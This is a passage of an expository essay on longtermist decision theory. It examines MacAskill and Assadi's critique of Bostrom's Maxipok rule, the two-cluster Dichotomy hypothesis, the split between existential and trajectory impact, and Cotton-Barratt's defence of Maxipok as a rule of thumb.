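or about four in ten million once we include the initial 1 per cent. MacAskill would reject the constant rate, since a successful lock-in is one whose risk of failure keeps falling. Schwitzgebel doubts that this can happen, because creative and intelligent descendants are unlikely to stay bound by our values, and a system rigid enough to bind them might fail to cope with unforeseen dangers.

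Schwitzgebel's argument does not help Maxipok, however, because he applies it to preventing extinction as well. He imagines that a year with humans and other species is worth X, a year with only the other species X/100, and a year on a planet that humans have ruined X/200. The next billion years would then be worth about 5 million X if we destroyed ourselves and ruined the planet in 10,000 years, but 10 million X if we died out peacefully now. In the second case, descendants of dolphins might even do better than we have. Schwitzgebel uses the example to show that such stories are easy to invent in either direction and that we have no good way to choose between them, not to recommend extinction.

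He still supports much of what longtermists do, including work on AI risk and climate change, for the sake of roughly the next thousand years. Over that period, a temporary improvement can be worth as much as a higher chance of survival. If every year would be equally good, making life 5 per cent better for 200 years is worth 10 ordinary years, as is raising the chance of having the full thousand years by one percentage point.

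## The two-cluster assumption stated precisely, 2026

Dichotomy and persistence scepticism both imply that people can do little to change the value of futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates changes in that value from changes in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi use it to state Maxipok and Dichotomy more exactly than Bostrom did, and to work out when Dichotomy supports Maxipok.

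### Splitting an action's effect in two

Let x be an action and b the baseline, in which someone wastes their time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take action x. Kx is the expected value of the future if they take action x and humanity avoids catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline.

If catastrophes are worth nothing, the expected value of the future is Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. The action therefore gains

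Px × Kx − Pb × Kb.

Adding Px × Kb and then subtracting it again doesn't change the total, but it lets us regroup the terms:

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's *existential impact*. It is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, assuming the action doesn't change how good surviving futures are. The second term is the action's *trajectory impact*, the gain from making surviving futures better.

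P and K correspond to Surviving and Flourishing in MacAskill's 2025 essays. Forethought's supplement to those essays points out that when there are many options, the one that is highest on one factor is unlikely to have the highest product of the two, unless the factors are perfectly correlated. A defender of Maxipok therefore has to explain why K would vary so little between options that people can ignore it.

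The formula counts any joint effect as trajectory impact. For example, an international agreement to slow the development of AGI might both reduce the risk of catastrophe and give people more time to decide what they want from the future. Suppose it raises P from 0.5 to 0.9 and K from 0.1 to 0.2. Its existential impact is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and its trajectory impact is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It would be equally valid to value the extra chance of survival at the new K, in which case the figures would be 0.08 and 0.05, and reducing risk would look more important. The total is 0.13 either way. When an action changes both factors a lot, there is no single correct answer to how much of its value comes from preventing catastrophe.

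Setting the value of catastrophes at zero is also a simplification, since a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. If only a value of exactly zero counted as a catastrophe, nearly all current work on the long-term future, including work to prevent an AI takeover, would count as improving K. Forethought therefore counts any value in a narrow band around zero as a catastrophe.

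### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the conflict between the two kinds of impact with a case they call *Strong World Government*. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments united under a strong central authority, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1 per cent to zero. But this government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time.

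If we ignore all other risks and give a surviving future without the government a value of 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact of forming the government is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01,

and its trajectory impact is

1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The total is −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would form the government, because that makes an OK outcome certain, even though expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

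The government would be worth forming only if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse. In general, the largest proportional loss worth accepting is (Px − Pb) / Px. Reducing the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, for instance, would justify a loss of up to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 per cent. So the conflict is most likely when the risk is already small and the remedy affects everything afterwards.

The case depends on the loss being permanent. If it had only a one in five chance of lasting, the two options would be about equally good.

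The example also depends on the danger ending soon. Terrorists who can kill everyone this century could presumably do so in the next. If, without a world government, they posed the same 1 per cent risk in each of the next six centuries, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.99^6, or about 94 per cent. Forming a government that removed the risk throughout would then be worth a 5 per cent loss, provided nearly all of the future's value comes after those centuries. The example proves that following Maxipok can lead to the worse option, but in a real decision, forming a world government could easily be the better one.

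Permanent authoritarian control would be an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough, but a 5 per cent loss is far smaller than the large fraction that Greaves requires. A defender of Maxipok would still be right to call it an existential catastrophe if the 5 per cent were an average over very different outcomes. For example, the government might have a 5 per cent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise do no harm.

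| Effect of forming the government | Px | Kx | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every future is 5% worse | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 5% chance of a worthless tyranny | 0.95 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

The expected loss is the same in both rows, but in the second row following Maxipok leads to the right choice, because the government makes an OK outcome less likely. Maxipok fails only when the harm consists of many futures becoming slightly worse. Anyone considering such a government would be unsure which kind of harm to expect, so the conflict may be smaller in practice than the example suggests.

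### Maxipok as a claim about the best actions

A rule of thumb can fail in one case and still be useful, so MacAskill and Assadi replace Maxipok with a claim that is either true or false. They state that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, every action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. They suggest that "near-best" could mean at least 90 per cent of the highest impact available, and "close to near-best" at least 88 per cent.

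Suppose the best available project gains 100 units, all by reducing existential risk, and no other project reduces the risk by more. A second project that gains 95 units, 90 of them from reducing risk, is consistent with the claim. A third project that also gains 95 units, but only 10 of them from reducing risk, makes the claim false, because it is near-best overall but far below 88 on existential impact. One such project in a high-stakes decision is enough to refute the claim. A reader of Forethought's summary complained that this version of Maxipok is much stronger than the original.

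The claim has the same form as an earlier definition of strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, say that in the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future. Their examples are a society or an individual choosing how to spend money on any cause, and an individual choosing a career. They measure benefits against a baseline in which the resources go to waste, and judge options by the information available at the time, not by how things turn out.

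Greaves and MacAskill explain that if their claim is true, people can find the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects. Similarly, if the precise version of Maxipok is true, people can discard any option that does little to reduce existential risk. This version does not imply that they should choose the option that reduces the risk most.

The precise claim can be true in a decision where following Bostrom's rule literally does harm. Suppose the Strong World Government case has a third option, in which governments monitor laboratories closely. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent and do no lasting harm. Monitoring gains 0.0095, so it is the only near-best option. It also has 95 per cent of the highest existential impact available, so the precise claim holds. But someone who tries to maximise the probability of an OK outcome will still form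 the world government, because that removes the last 0.05 per cent of risk, and will lose 0.04.

The claim is also compatible with large trajectory impacts, provided they come from actions that reduce existential risk about as much as any other action does. For example, one project might gain 100 units of value by preventing catastrophe and 100 more by improving the futures in which humanity survives, while the next-best project gains 100 units by preventing catastrophe and none by improving those futures. The claim would still be true, even though half of the best project's value comes from improving the future.

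### What "no matter what actions we take" adds

The precise version of Dichotomy concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. MacAskill and Assadi say that the probability distribution of this difference is "very strongly bimodal", with one peak at low or near-zero value, another at high positive value, and little probability between them. They say this holds "no matter what actions we take", so nobody can move the future to a value outside the two clusters.

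Without this last clause, Dichotomy would do little to support Maxipok. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and that every surviving society would drift towards the same mediocre way of life, worth 0.5 of the best feasible future. Possible futures then form two perfectly sharp clusters, at 0 and 0.5. But if a reform could move the second cluster to 0.9, it would gain

0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32,

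whereas removing all the risk would gain only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Someone who wants to defend Maxipok by appealing to two clusters therefore needs evidence about what people can change as well as about how the future is likely to go.

MacAskill and Assadi measure the difference that our descendants make, which excludes the value that distant aliens would create whatever happens here. But aliens might also use resources that would otherwise be ours, and according to Forethought's supplement, this affects where catastrophes fall on the scale. Suppose that excellent use of all the resources within our reach has a value of 1, and that if nobody from Earth settled space, aliens would eventually make excellent use of half of them. Extinction then makes a difference of 0, because the aliens still create 0.5. A human civilisation that takes all the resources and makes excellent use of all of them makes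 a difference of +0.5, while a mindless AI that takes them all and fills space with worthless structures makes a difference of −0.5.

These futures form three clusters, with extinction halfway between the other two. Maxipok treats extinction and the AI takeover alike, though preventing the takeover would be worth twice as much as preventing extinction. Forethought suggests setting the takeover's value to zero when comparing preventing it with efforts to improve the future. Extinction is then worth 0.5, so the two catastrophes still differ in value. Dichotomy is therefore easier to believe if aliens are unlikely to settle our part of space.

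### Why two clusters are not enough

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that Dichotomy doesn't entail Maxipok without further assumptions. They add two, which they consider fairly innocuous and do not challenge:

1. People can meaningfully change the total probability of the futures in the catastrophe cluster.
2. Any gain from moving futures around within a cluster is very small compared with the difference in value between the clusters.

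They argue that, given these assumptions, trajectory impact must be very small compared with existential impact. Almost all the value of an action that is near-best overall must then come from reducing existential risk, so the action must also be close to near-best on existential impact.

The argument is less secure than it looks, because preventing a catastrophe usually makes a small share of futures much better, while improving institutions or values may make a large share slightly better. Moving 1 per cent of futures from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising every future by 0.01. Strong World Government could therefore be consistent with Dichotomy, since forming the government never takes a future out of the high cluster if that cluster includes everything from 0.9 to 1. A loss of 0.05 is small compared with the distance between the clusters, but it is five times the gain from removing a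 1 per cent risk.

The problem remains even if the clusters are much narrower. Suppose that every catastrophe scores 0, every surviving future scores between 0.99 and 1, and the chance of survival is 0.8. The best project for reducing risk raises that chance by only 0.001. Another project raises all surviving futures from 0.99 to 1. The first gains

0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001,

and the second gains

0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008,

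about eight times as much. The clusters could hardly be sharper, and the second assumption seems to be true, since 0.01 is tiny compared with 0.99. The first assumption has to exclude this case. A change in the probability of catastrophe is therefore "meaningful" only if it is large compared with what people could achieve within the high cluster.

We can work out how large, using MacAskill and Assadi's illustrative thresholds. Let M be the highest existential impact available, and suppose for simplicity that no option makes surviving futures worse. The best option overall then gains at least M, so a near-best one gains at least 0.9M. At least 0.88M of this is guaranteed to come from reducing existential risk only if no option has a trajectory impact above 0.02M.

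If the best risk-reduction project raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.81, this means no project can make surviving futures more than about 0.025 per cent better. If "close to near-best" meant 80 per cent instead of 88, the limit would be about 0.125 per cent. Both limits are very demanding, and they become stricter as existential risk gets harder to reduce.

The clusters themselves don't have to be that narrow, though. Surviving futures could differ by several per cent and the limits would still hold, if the same money or effort could shift those futures by only a minute fraction of that range. A small donor who can barely affect the risk of extinction can probably barely affect the values of future civilisations either. The important comparison is between the two effects of the same resources, and the shape of the distribution gives little information about it.

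### How the rest of the argument fits together

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three possible supports for Dichotomy. Two of them, a wide basin of attraction and a low ceiling on value, would keep K close to its maximum whatever people do now.

The third support, the extremity of the best, is the hypothesis that the most efficient uses of resources produce far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. On this hypothesis, most surviving societies fall in the low cluster, however pleasant they are, because they will not use their resources that way. Persuading future leaders to adopt the best uses would then count as reducing existential risk, since it would raise P rather than K.

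MacAskill and Assadi reject the first two supports and are undecided about the third. They also make two general objections to Dichotomy. First, groups with different values may divide the resources in space, so that the future as a whole has intermediate value. Second, people unsure whether Dichotomy is true have to take account of other possible distributions, many of which have no such clusters.

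The paper treats persistence separately because persistence scepticism does not require clusters. If that scepticism is correct, Kx equals Kb for every action and trajectory impact is zero, however much surviving futures vary. To establish that trajectory impact matters, MacAskill and Assadi therefore have to refute Dichotomy and also show that something short of a catastrophe can permanently change K.

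## Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest, and what follows if resources are divided

Two of the three supports for Dichotomy, a wide basin of attraction and a low ceiling on value, imply that most surviving societies would end up near the top of the scale. The third, the extremity of the best, is the claim that a few uses of resources produce far more value than almost any other likely use. It implies that most surviving societies would miss those few uses and end up near the bottom.

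*Beyond Existential Risk* calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only thing that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A future in which society devotes its resources to valorium is enormously good. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, a future in which society does something else is almost certainly worth a tiny fraction as much, even if everyone in it is happy. Futures would then form two clusters even if societies did not converge and total value had no limit.

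### The thousandfold test

MacAskill and Assadi turn the hypothesis into a numerical test. It covers all the ways people are likely to use resources if humanity survives the near future, each rated by the value it produces per unit of resources. The test excludes uses that produce nothing or do harm, and then the very best uses, meaning any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The hypothesis is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses within 10 per cent of the most efficient one.

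This is a demanding test. Suppose that 1 per cent of resources go to valorium, which scores 1. If even 0.2 per cent of the remaining good uses score 0.5, they alone raise the average to 0.001, and the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis therefore requires that hardly anyone comes close to the best use without reaching it, not just that most uses are poor.

The test also leaves out harmful uses. If the worst uses of resources are as extreme as the best, some futures could be as far below zero in value as the best ones are above it, which would make three clusters instead of two.

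The value of likely futures depends on how future people will choose to use resources, and their choices will cover a minuscule part of what is possible. So although almost all possible ways of arranging matter and energy have no value, it does not follow that almost all likely ways have little value, as one argument for the hypothesis would require. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars reliably.

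Showing that value per unit has a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve, is also not enough. Suppose that the logarithm of value per unit follows a bell curve, which makes value per unit itself heavy-tailed. Suppose also that physics rules out anything more than six standard deviations above the middle, a level that only about one use in a billion would otherwise exceed. If each standard deviation multiplies value per unit by 2.7, the best uses are about 240 times as good as the average of the rest and the hypothesis is false, but if the multiplier is 7.4, they are about 24,000 times as good and the hypothesis is true.

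The real distribution must be more complicated than this. It includes negative values, and it has an upper limit because a given amount of energy can support only so much computation. MacAskill and Assadi also expect extra probability at the very top, since some people will try to do as much good as possible, and a little at the very bottom, since a much smaller number may try to do harm.

### How much better the best experiences are

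MacAskill and Assadi look first at evidence about pleasure, on the assumption that it is the only thing of value. Some people report experiences far beyond ordinary happiness. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a few seconds of bliss for which one could give up ten years of life. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, his claim implies that each of those seconds was worth about 60 million ordinary ones, though neither he nor Russell had to make the trade.

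In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) looked for the same pattern in a wider group. They hypothesize that people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as their mildest, and are common enough to matter for policy. In 2019 they ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They kept 97 responses after removing 13 that appeared to come from bots or from people who weren't taking the survey seriously.

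Survey respondents recalled their most and second most pleasurable experiences, rated each from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the first had been. They also answered the same questions about pain. Among the 77 clearest answers about pleasure, the median ratio was 2, and the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 3.5. A few much larger answers raised the mean to 6. Most people also gave a larger ratio than their own scores implied. For example, someone might score two experiences 10 and 8 but call the first twice as intense. This pattern suggests that ordinary scales understate the differences between extreme experiences.

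Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think a hundredfold range is easy to reach if the top two experiences already differ by a factor of two, since seven doublings make 128. This is suggestive, but the gap between a person's top two experiences is likely to be larger than most of the gaps below it. They also simulated people whose experiences came from either a bell curve or a heavy-tailed distribution, and the heavy-tailed version fitted the answers better. However, they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios.

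They describe their support for the hypothesis as cautious. People may exaggerate, misremember or struggle with ratios, and some gave inconsistent answers, such as scoring their second most intense experience above their most intense.

Even if they are right, a hundredfold range falls far short of what the extremity of the best requires. They compare the most intense experiences with the mildest, but the thousandfold test compares the best uses with the average of the others. If the mildest pleasure scores 1, the average 5 and the most intense 100, the most intense is only 20 times as good as the average. It would have to score more than 5,000 to pass the test.

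Research on perception seems to suggest the opposite. Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting level. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Making a light a thousand times stronger would then add only three times as much perceived brightness as making it ten times stronger. If pleasure works like this, extreme pleasures should be rare.

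Berkovich and Meiran, in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, tested whether Weber's law applies to emotions. They showed 34 undergraduates, 29 of them women, pictures chosen to produce emotions of different strengths, and asked whether each made them feel pleasant or unpleasant (Hedrih 2023, *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*). They used the choices and response times to estimate how strong each feeling was and how precisely the students could judge it. The students' judgements became less precise as the pictures became more pleasant, as Weber's law predicts, but there was no such pattern for unpleasant pictures.

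The follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), found the same result when the researchers asked about positive feelings. When they asked about negative feelings, the result reversed, and only unpleasantness followed the law. The participants were again undergraduates, none of them depressed.

These experiments are weak evidence against the view that the best experiences are far better than the rest. They measured how precisely people can judge a feeling. Deriving a logarithmic curve from that requires Fechner's further assumption that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that a pain can get worse by an amount too small for the person to be sure of. The experiments also used pictures on a home computer, which can't produce anything like the joys that Russell and Dostoevsky described.

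MacAskill and Assadi add that pleasure might be logarithmic within each kind of experience but still vary enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding even one is many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

### Gambling on the best possible experience

Another approach is to ask what people would give up for the best possible experience. In informal polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that most people would refuse a 50 per cent risk of death for the chance of an indefinitely long life of maximally good experiences. This may only show that people don't want to die, so MacAskill and Assadi also offer two choices that don't involve death.

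In both choices, one option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are, on balance, no better than being unconscious. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience for certain, followed by the rest of the ten years at that neutral level.

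Someone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure should take the gamble if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best of their life. They should take the three days if it is more than about 1,200 times as good, since ten years contain about 1,200 three-day periods. MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is intuitively better in both cases, or at least that the answer is unclear. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, though they admit that we may be unable to imagine what we are turning down.

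The intuition also concerns a larger gap than the hypothesis requires, at least if future lives resemble ours. Suppose the best experiences of your life are 20 times as good as an average good use of resources. Valorium would then pass the thousandfold test if it were just over 50 times as good as those experiences, and you could believe it is that good and still sensibly take the guarantee. But if ordinary life in the future is much better than the best moments of our lives, the hypothesis requires a larger gap than the one in these choices.

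Human experience may be a poor guide to what is possible, because evolution did not select for wellbeing. An animal can be killed in minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. This may be why it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than great joy. Minds with a different history might feel joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

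People's reports can therefore show that some level of pleasure is possible, but not that nothing better is. The comparison also depends on how well future societies will use resources when they aren't aiming for the best, and the reports are little evidence of that. If people can redesign their minds to feel far more joy, many may do so for their own sake, which could raise the average along with the maximum.

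Other theories of wellbeing make the question even harder. Suppose wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and we create a being that wants a wonderful life vastly more than anyone now wants anything. It may gain vastly more than we do from getting that life, or it may gain less than we do from an ordinary one. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is hard to say whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be 1,000 times as good as enjoying a sunset.

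MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest. In their summary for Forethought they are slightly less favourable, calling the hypothesis not obviously wrong but adding "we wouldn't bet on it". Agnosticism seems right, since the evidence covers only one kind of mind and the answer depends on choices nobody has made yet.

### If several groups share the universe

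Even if the extremity of the best is true, futures might not fall into two clusters. The argument for two clusters depends on the assumption that a future society either makes valorium or doesn't. But different groups may control different parts of space, and that division may last if star systems are hard to conquer. If everything except valorium is worth almost nothing, the value of the whole future is roughly proportional to the share of resources that people use to make valorium, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

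The same objection applies to a wide basin of attraction. Some groups might converge on a near-best society while others start outside the basin and never enter it. Individuals may also divide their resources, spending some on themselves, some on what is really good and some on a mistaken idea of the good. All of this can happen without anyone changing their values after space is settled. Trade between groups, however, could raise the total value above the share of resources that valorium's supporters control.

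Small changes in these shares matter. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and that people who would make valorium are on course to control 20 per cent of all resources. Raising their share by one percentage point gains

0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

of the best feasible value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

The first change is worth four times as much, but it does not prevent an existential catastrophe, because a future worth 0.20 is not drastically worse than one worth 0.21.

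Division matters less if value has a low ceiling. A modest share of resources might then be enough to bring the future close to the maximum, provided the other groups only waste theirs. If they instead create suffering, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, the future could still be anything from fairly good to terrible.

MacAskill and Assadi do not estimate how likely it is that groups with different values will divide space between them. If one group ends up controlling all resources and uses them all in the same way, possible futures again cluster near worthless and near best, because the best uses are so much better than the rest.

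### Whether many groups average out

One reader of the argument suspected that division could support Dichotomy. If space contains a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones should average out. All surviving futures would then be worth about the same, and the most important thing would be to survive until the division.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose that *n* groups have equal shares, that each independently has a 20 per cent chance of making valorium, and that those that don't are worth nothing. The average value of the future is 0.2 whatever *n* is. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from that average, is

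√(0.2 × 0.8 / n) = 0.4 / √n.

| Number of groups | Average value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

With one group, the future is worth either 0 or 1. With four, it has about a 41 per cent chance of being worth 0.25 and about an 18 per cent chance of being worth more. With 10,000, it is very likely to be worth between 0.19 and 0.21. Dividing resources among many small groups would therefore make the likely values cluster tightly, but far below the value of the best feasible future.

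However, Maxipok follows only if nobody can change the 20 per cent. If better moral education raised each group's chance to 21 per cent, the expected value of a surviving future would rise by 0.01 however many groups there were. With more groups, this improvement is more dependable because chance affects the total less. Changing the values of one group among 10,000 would achieve very little, but something that affects all of them, such as the rules under which people first divide space, could achieve much more.

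The groups would also probably not be independent, since they would all come from Earth and might share cultures, laws or AI systems. If the correlation between any two groups is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.2 even with 10,000 groups, the same as with four independent groups. Unequal shares have a similar effect. If one group controls half of everything, the standard deviation is at least 0.2, however finely the others divide the rest.

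### Uncertainty about the clusters themselves

Few people can be sure whether societies will converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you give equal credence to two possibilities: either every surviving future is near-best and scores about 1, or surviving futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. You should then think a surviving future has a 40 per cent chance of scoring between 0.1 and 0.9, which is much too high for two sharp clusters.

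They point out that this argument is too quick, because it assumes that a score of 1 is equally good in both cases. Suppose the best future would be 1,000 times as good if Dichotomy were true. On that larger scale, all the spread-out futures score between 0 and 0.001. This puts them in the bottom cluster with the catastrophes, so the distribution has two clusters again.

A much smaller difference in stakes can change what someone should do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and compare two projects. One raises it by a percentage point. The other makes surviving futures better by 0.05, but only if they are spread out. Let a near-best future be R times as good under Dichotomy as it would be otherwise. With equal credence in each possibility, the survival project gains

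0.5 × 0.01 × R + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005R + 0.0025,

and the other gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. If R is 1, improving the future is more than twice as good. But once R is above 3.5, increasing the chance of survival is better. A defender of Maxipok therefore does not need to show that the overall distribution has two sharp clusters. It may be enough to show that somewhat more is at stake if Dichotomy is true.

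MacAskill and Assadi consider whether any of the three supports for Dichotomy would raise the stakes in this way. For a wide basin of attraction, the argument would rest on two claims. The first is that societies would converge on the best values if there were objective moral truths, so a lack of convergence means there are none. The second is that less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first claim because people could know the moral truth and ignore it, or arrange never to hear it. They find the second hard to assess.

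The reader who raised the averaging objection also rejected the second claim. Quasi-realists think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing independent moral facts, but they still use ordinary moral language. A quasi-realist who wants to help the poor can say that helping them would have been right even if nobody had wanted to, and need not agree that everything is permissible if moral realism is false. More generally, it is unclear what "stakes" could mean here apart from how strongly we should prefer one outcome to another. People can care just as much about the future without believing in objective moral truths.

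### Comparing value under different theories

The other two supports require comparing amounts of value across moral theories, which is like converting between currencies without an exchange rate. A theory can imply that the best future is ten times as good as another, but not how that difference compares with a gain under a rival theory. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons and whether they are meaningful.

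MacAskill and Assadi list five possible methods. Each picks one quantity and assumes that it is equally large on every theory. Two example theories show how the methods differ. On the first, which has no ceiling, the best feasible future scores 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −1. On the second, which has a ceiling but a much lower floor, the same futures score 1, 0 and −10. The last column gives the value of the best future on the second theory, converted to the first theory's scale.

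| Method | What it treats as equal on both theories | Best future on the theory with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The gap between best and worst | 0.18 |
| Best-zero | The gap between best and zero | 1 |
| Worst-zero | The gap between worst and zero | 0.1 |
| Variance | How much scores vary, here across the three futures | 0.16 |
| Standard value | The badness of some familiar event, such as stubbing a toe | 0.001 |

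The last figure assumes that stubbing a toe reduces value by a billionth of the difference between zero and the best future on the theory with a ceiling, and by a trillionth on the theory without one.

None of the methods makes the best future better on the theory with a ceiling, so a low ceiling does not seem to raise the stakes. (MacAskill and Assadi say that Range makes the best futures equally good, but this is true only if the worst futures are equally bad as well. The correction strengthens their case.)

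Variance is less reliable here than the others because it depends on which futures we include. Suppose we compare 100 futures, none worse than extinction. On the theory without a ceiling, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On the theory with a low ceiling, 99 score about 1 and only extinction scores 0. Because the scores vary less on the second theory, the method scales them up, which makes the best future about three times as good as on the first. MacAskill and Assadi avoid this result by assuming that, on a theory with a ceiling, the worst futures are much further from zero than the best ones, which is plausible but not certain.

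The extremity of the best has a better chance of raising the stakes. Suppose you are equally unsure between a theory on which valorium is 10 times as good as ordinary uses of resources and one on which it is 1,000 times as good. If both theories agree about the value of ordinary uses, as Standard value might imply, valorium is on average

(10 + 1,000) / 2 = 505

times as good. If they agree about the value of valorium instead, as under Best-zero, ordinary uses score 0.1 on one theory and 0.001 on the other. Their average is about 0.05, which makes valorium only about 20 times as good. The same beliefs give very different results, and nobody knows which method is right.

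Fixing the value of ordinary uses also leads to a regress. If we give extra weight to a theory because it makes valorium 1,000 times as good, we should also consider theories on which valorium is 100,000 or 10 billion times as good. The table uses invented credences that fall by a factor of 100 at each of the last two steps.

| How many times as good valorium is | Credence | Contribution to the average |
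|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.9 | about 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 100,000 |

The least likely theory now accounts for nearly all of the total, and an even more extreme theory could outweigh it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the St Petersburg game, whose average prize is infinite. They take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to theories that assign extreme value.

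Someone could stop the regress by making their credence fall faster than the value of valorium rises. But MacAskill and Assadi think we know too little about the subject for such a steep fall to be reasonable. Physical limits don't obviously help either, because they restrict what people can build but not how highly a moral theory might value it.

Even if this method were right, the problem of divided resources would remain. The better valorium is than everything else, the more it matters whether the people who would make it control 20 or 21 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

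## Maxipok as a practical rule and the rules proposed in its place

Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if following it is sometimes a mistake. Cotton-Barratt defended Maxipok on this basis in January 2026, in comments on the forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper (collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that we should judge such a rule by how often it guides people well compared with other rules they might reasonably have followed, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it is false.

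A few counterexamples therefore prove little. Suppose someone will face 100 decisions. In 90 of them, the option that most reduces existential risk is the best by 1 unit of value, and in the other 10 a different option is better by 5 units. Always following Maxipok loses 10 × 5 = 50 units. Another person tries to estimate each option's full effect on the future and picks the wrong one with probability *e*. They lose

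90*e* + 50*e* = 140*e*,

so Maxipok does better if *e* is above about 36 per cent. People who try to predict the quality of distant civilisations could easily be wrong that often.

This example assumes that people can tell which option reduces risk the most. A reader of Forethought's newsletter called that assumption the main problem with Maxipok. We may not know whether it is safer to slow AI development down or to press on and hope to solve alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system. If followers of Maxipok misjudge which option is safer a fifth of the time, they lose 58 units in the example instead of 50. The other person can then be wrong up to 41 per cent of the time and still do better. But the objection also applies to rival rules, because someone who wants to improve the long-run future also has to decide whether to slow AI down.

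Cotton-Barratt thinks the critics' real target is "strong maxipok", his term for the claim that nearly everyone who wants the best consequences, impartially considered, should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He roughly accepts Dichotomy but rejects strong maxipok, because other rules of thumb may work better. He concedes that Bostrom sometimes writes as if he accepted strong maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's 2003 statement that utilitarians should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The critics therefore had some basis for attributing the strong view to him, although that statement applied only to utilitarians.

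Cotton-Barratt doubts he would have accepted the critics' precise version of Maxipok even when he generally believed in the rule. A single excellent project that does little about existential risk can refute that version, but he would want practical guidance on finding such projects before giving up the original. He accepts that MacAskill and Assadi suggest some projects, but says they don't argue that pursuing them would do more good on average than following Maxipok.

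This criticism of the recommendations is fair, but it is less damaging to the paper's main argument, which is that existential risk should not be the sole priority. Someone who knows of a better project has a reason to fund it, whatever rule other people follow. A donor who knows of none may still do best by following Maxipok.

### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt also thinks that because the critics attacked such a strong rule, they had to consider an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy, which he guesses Bostrom would not have supported in 2013. He finds a weaker form more plausible. It concerns things people could lock in that would have predictable effects on the long-run future and move us away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could expect without them, and so would already count as existential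 catastrophes.

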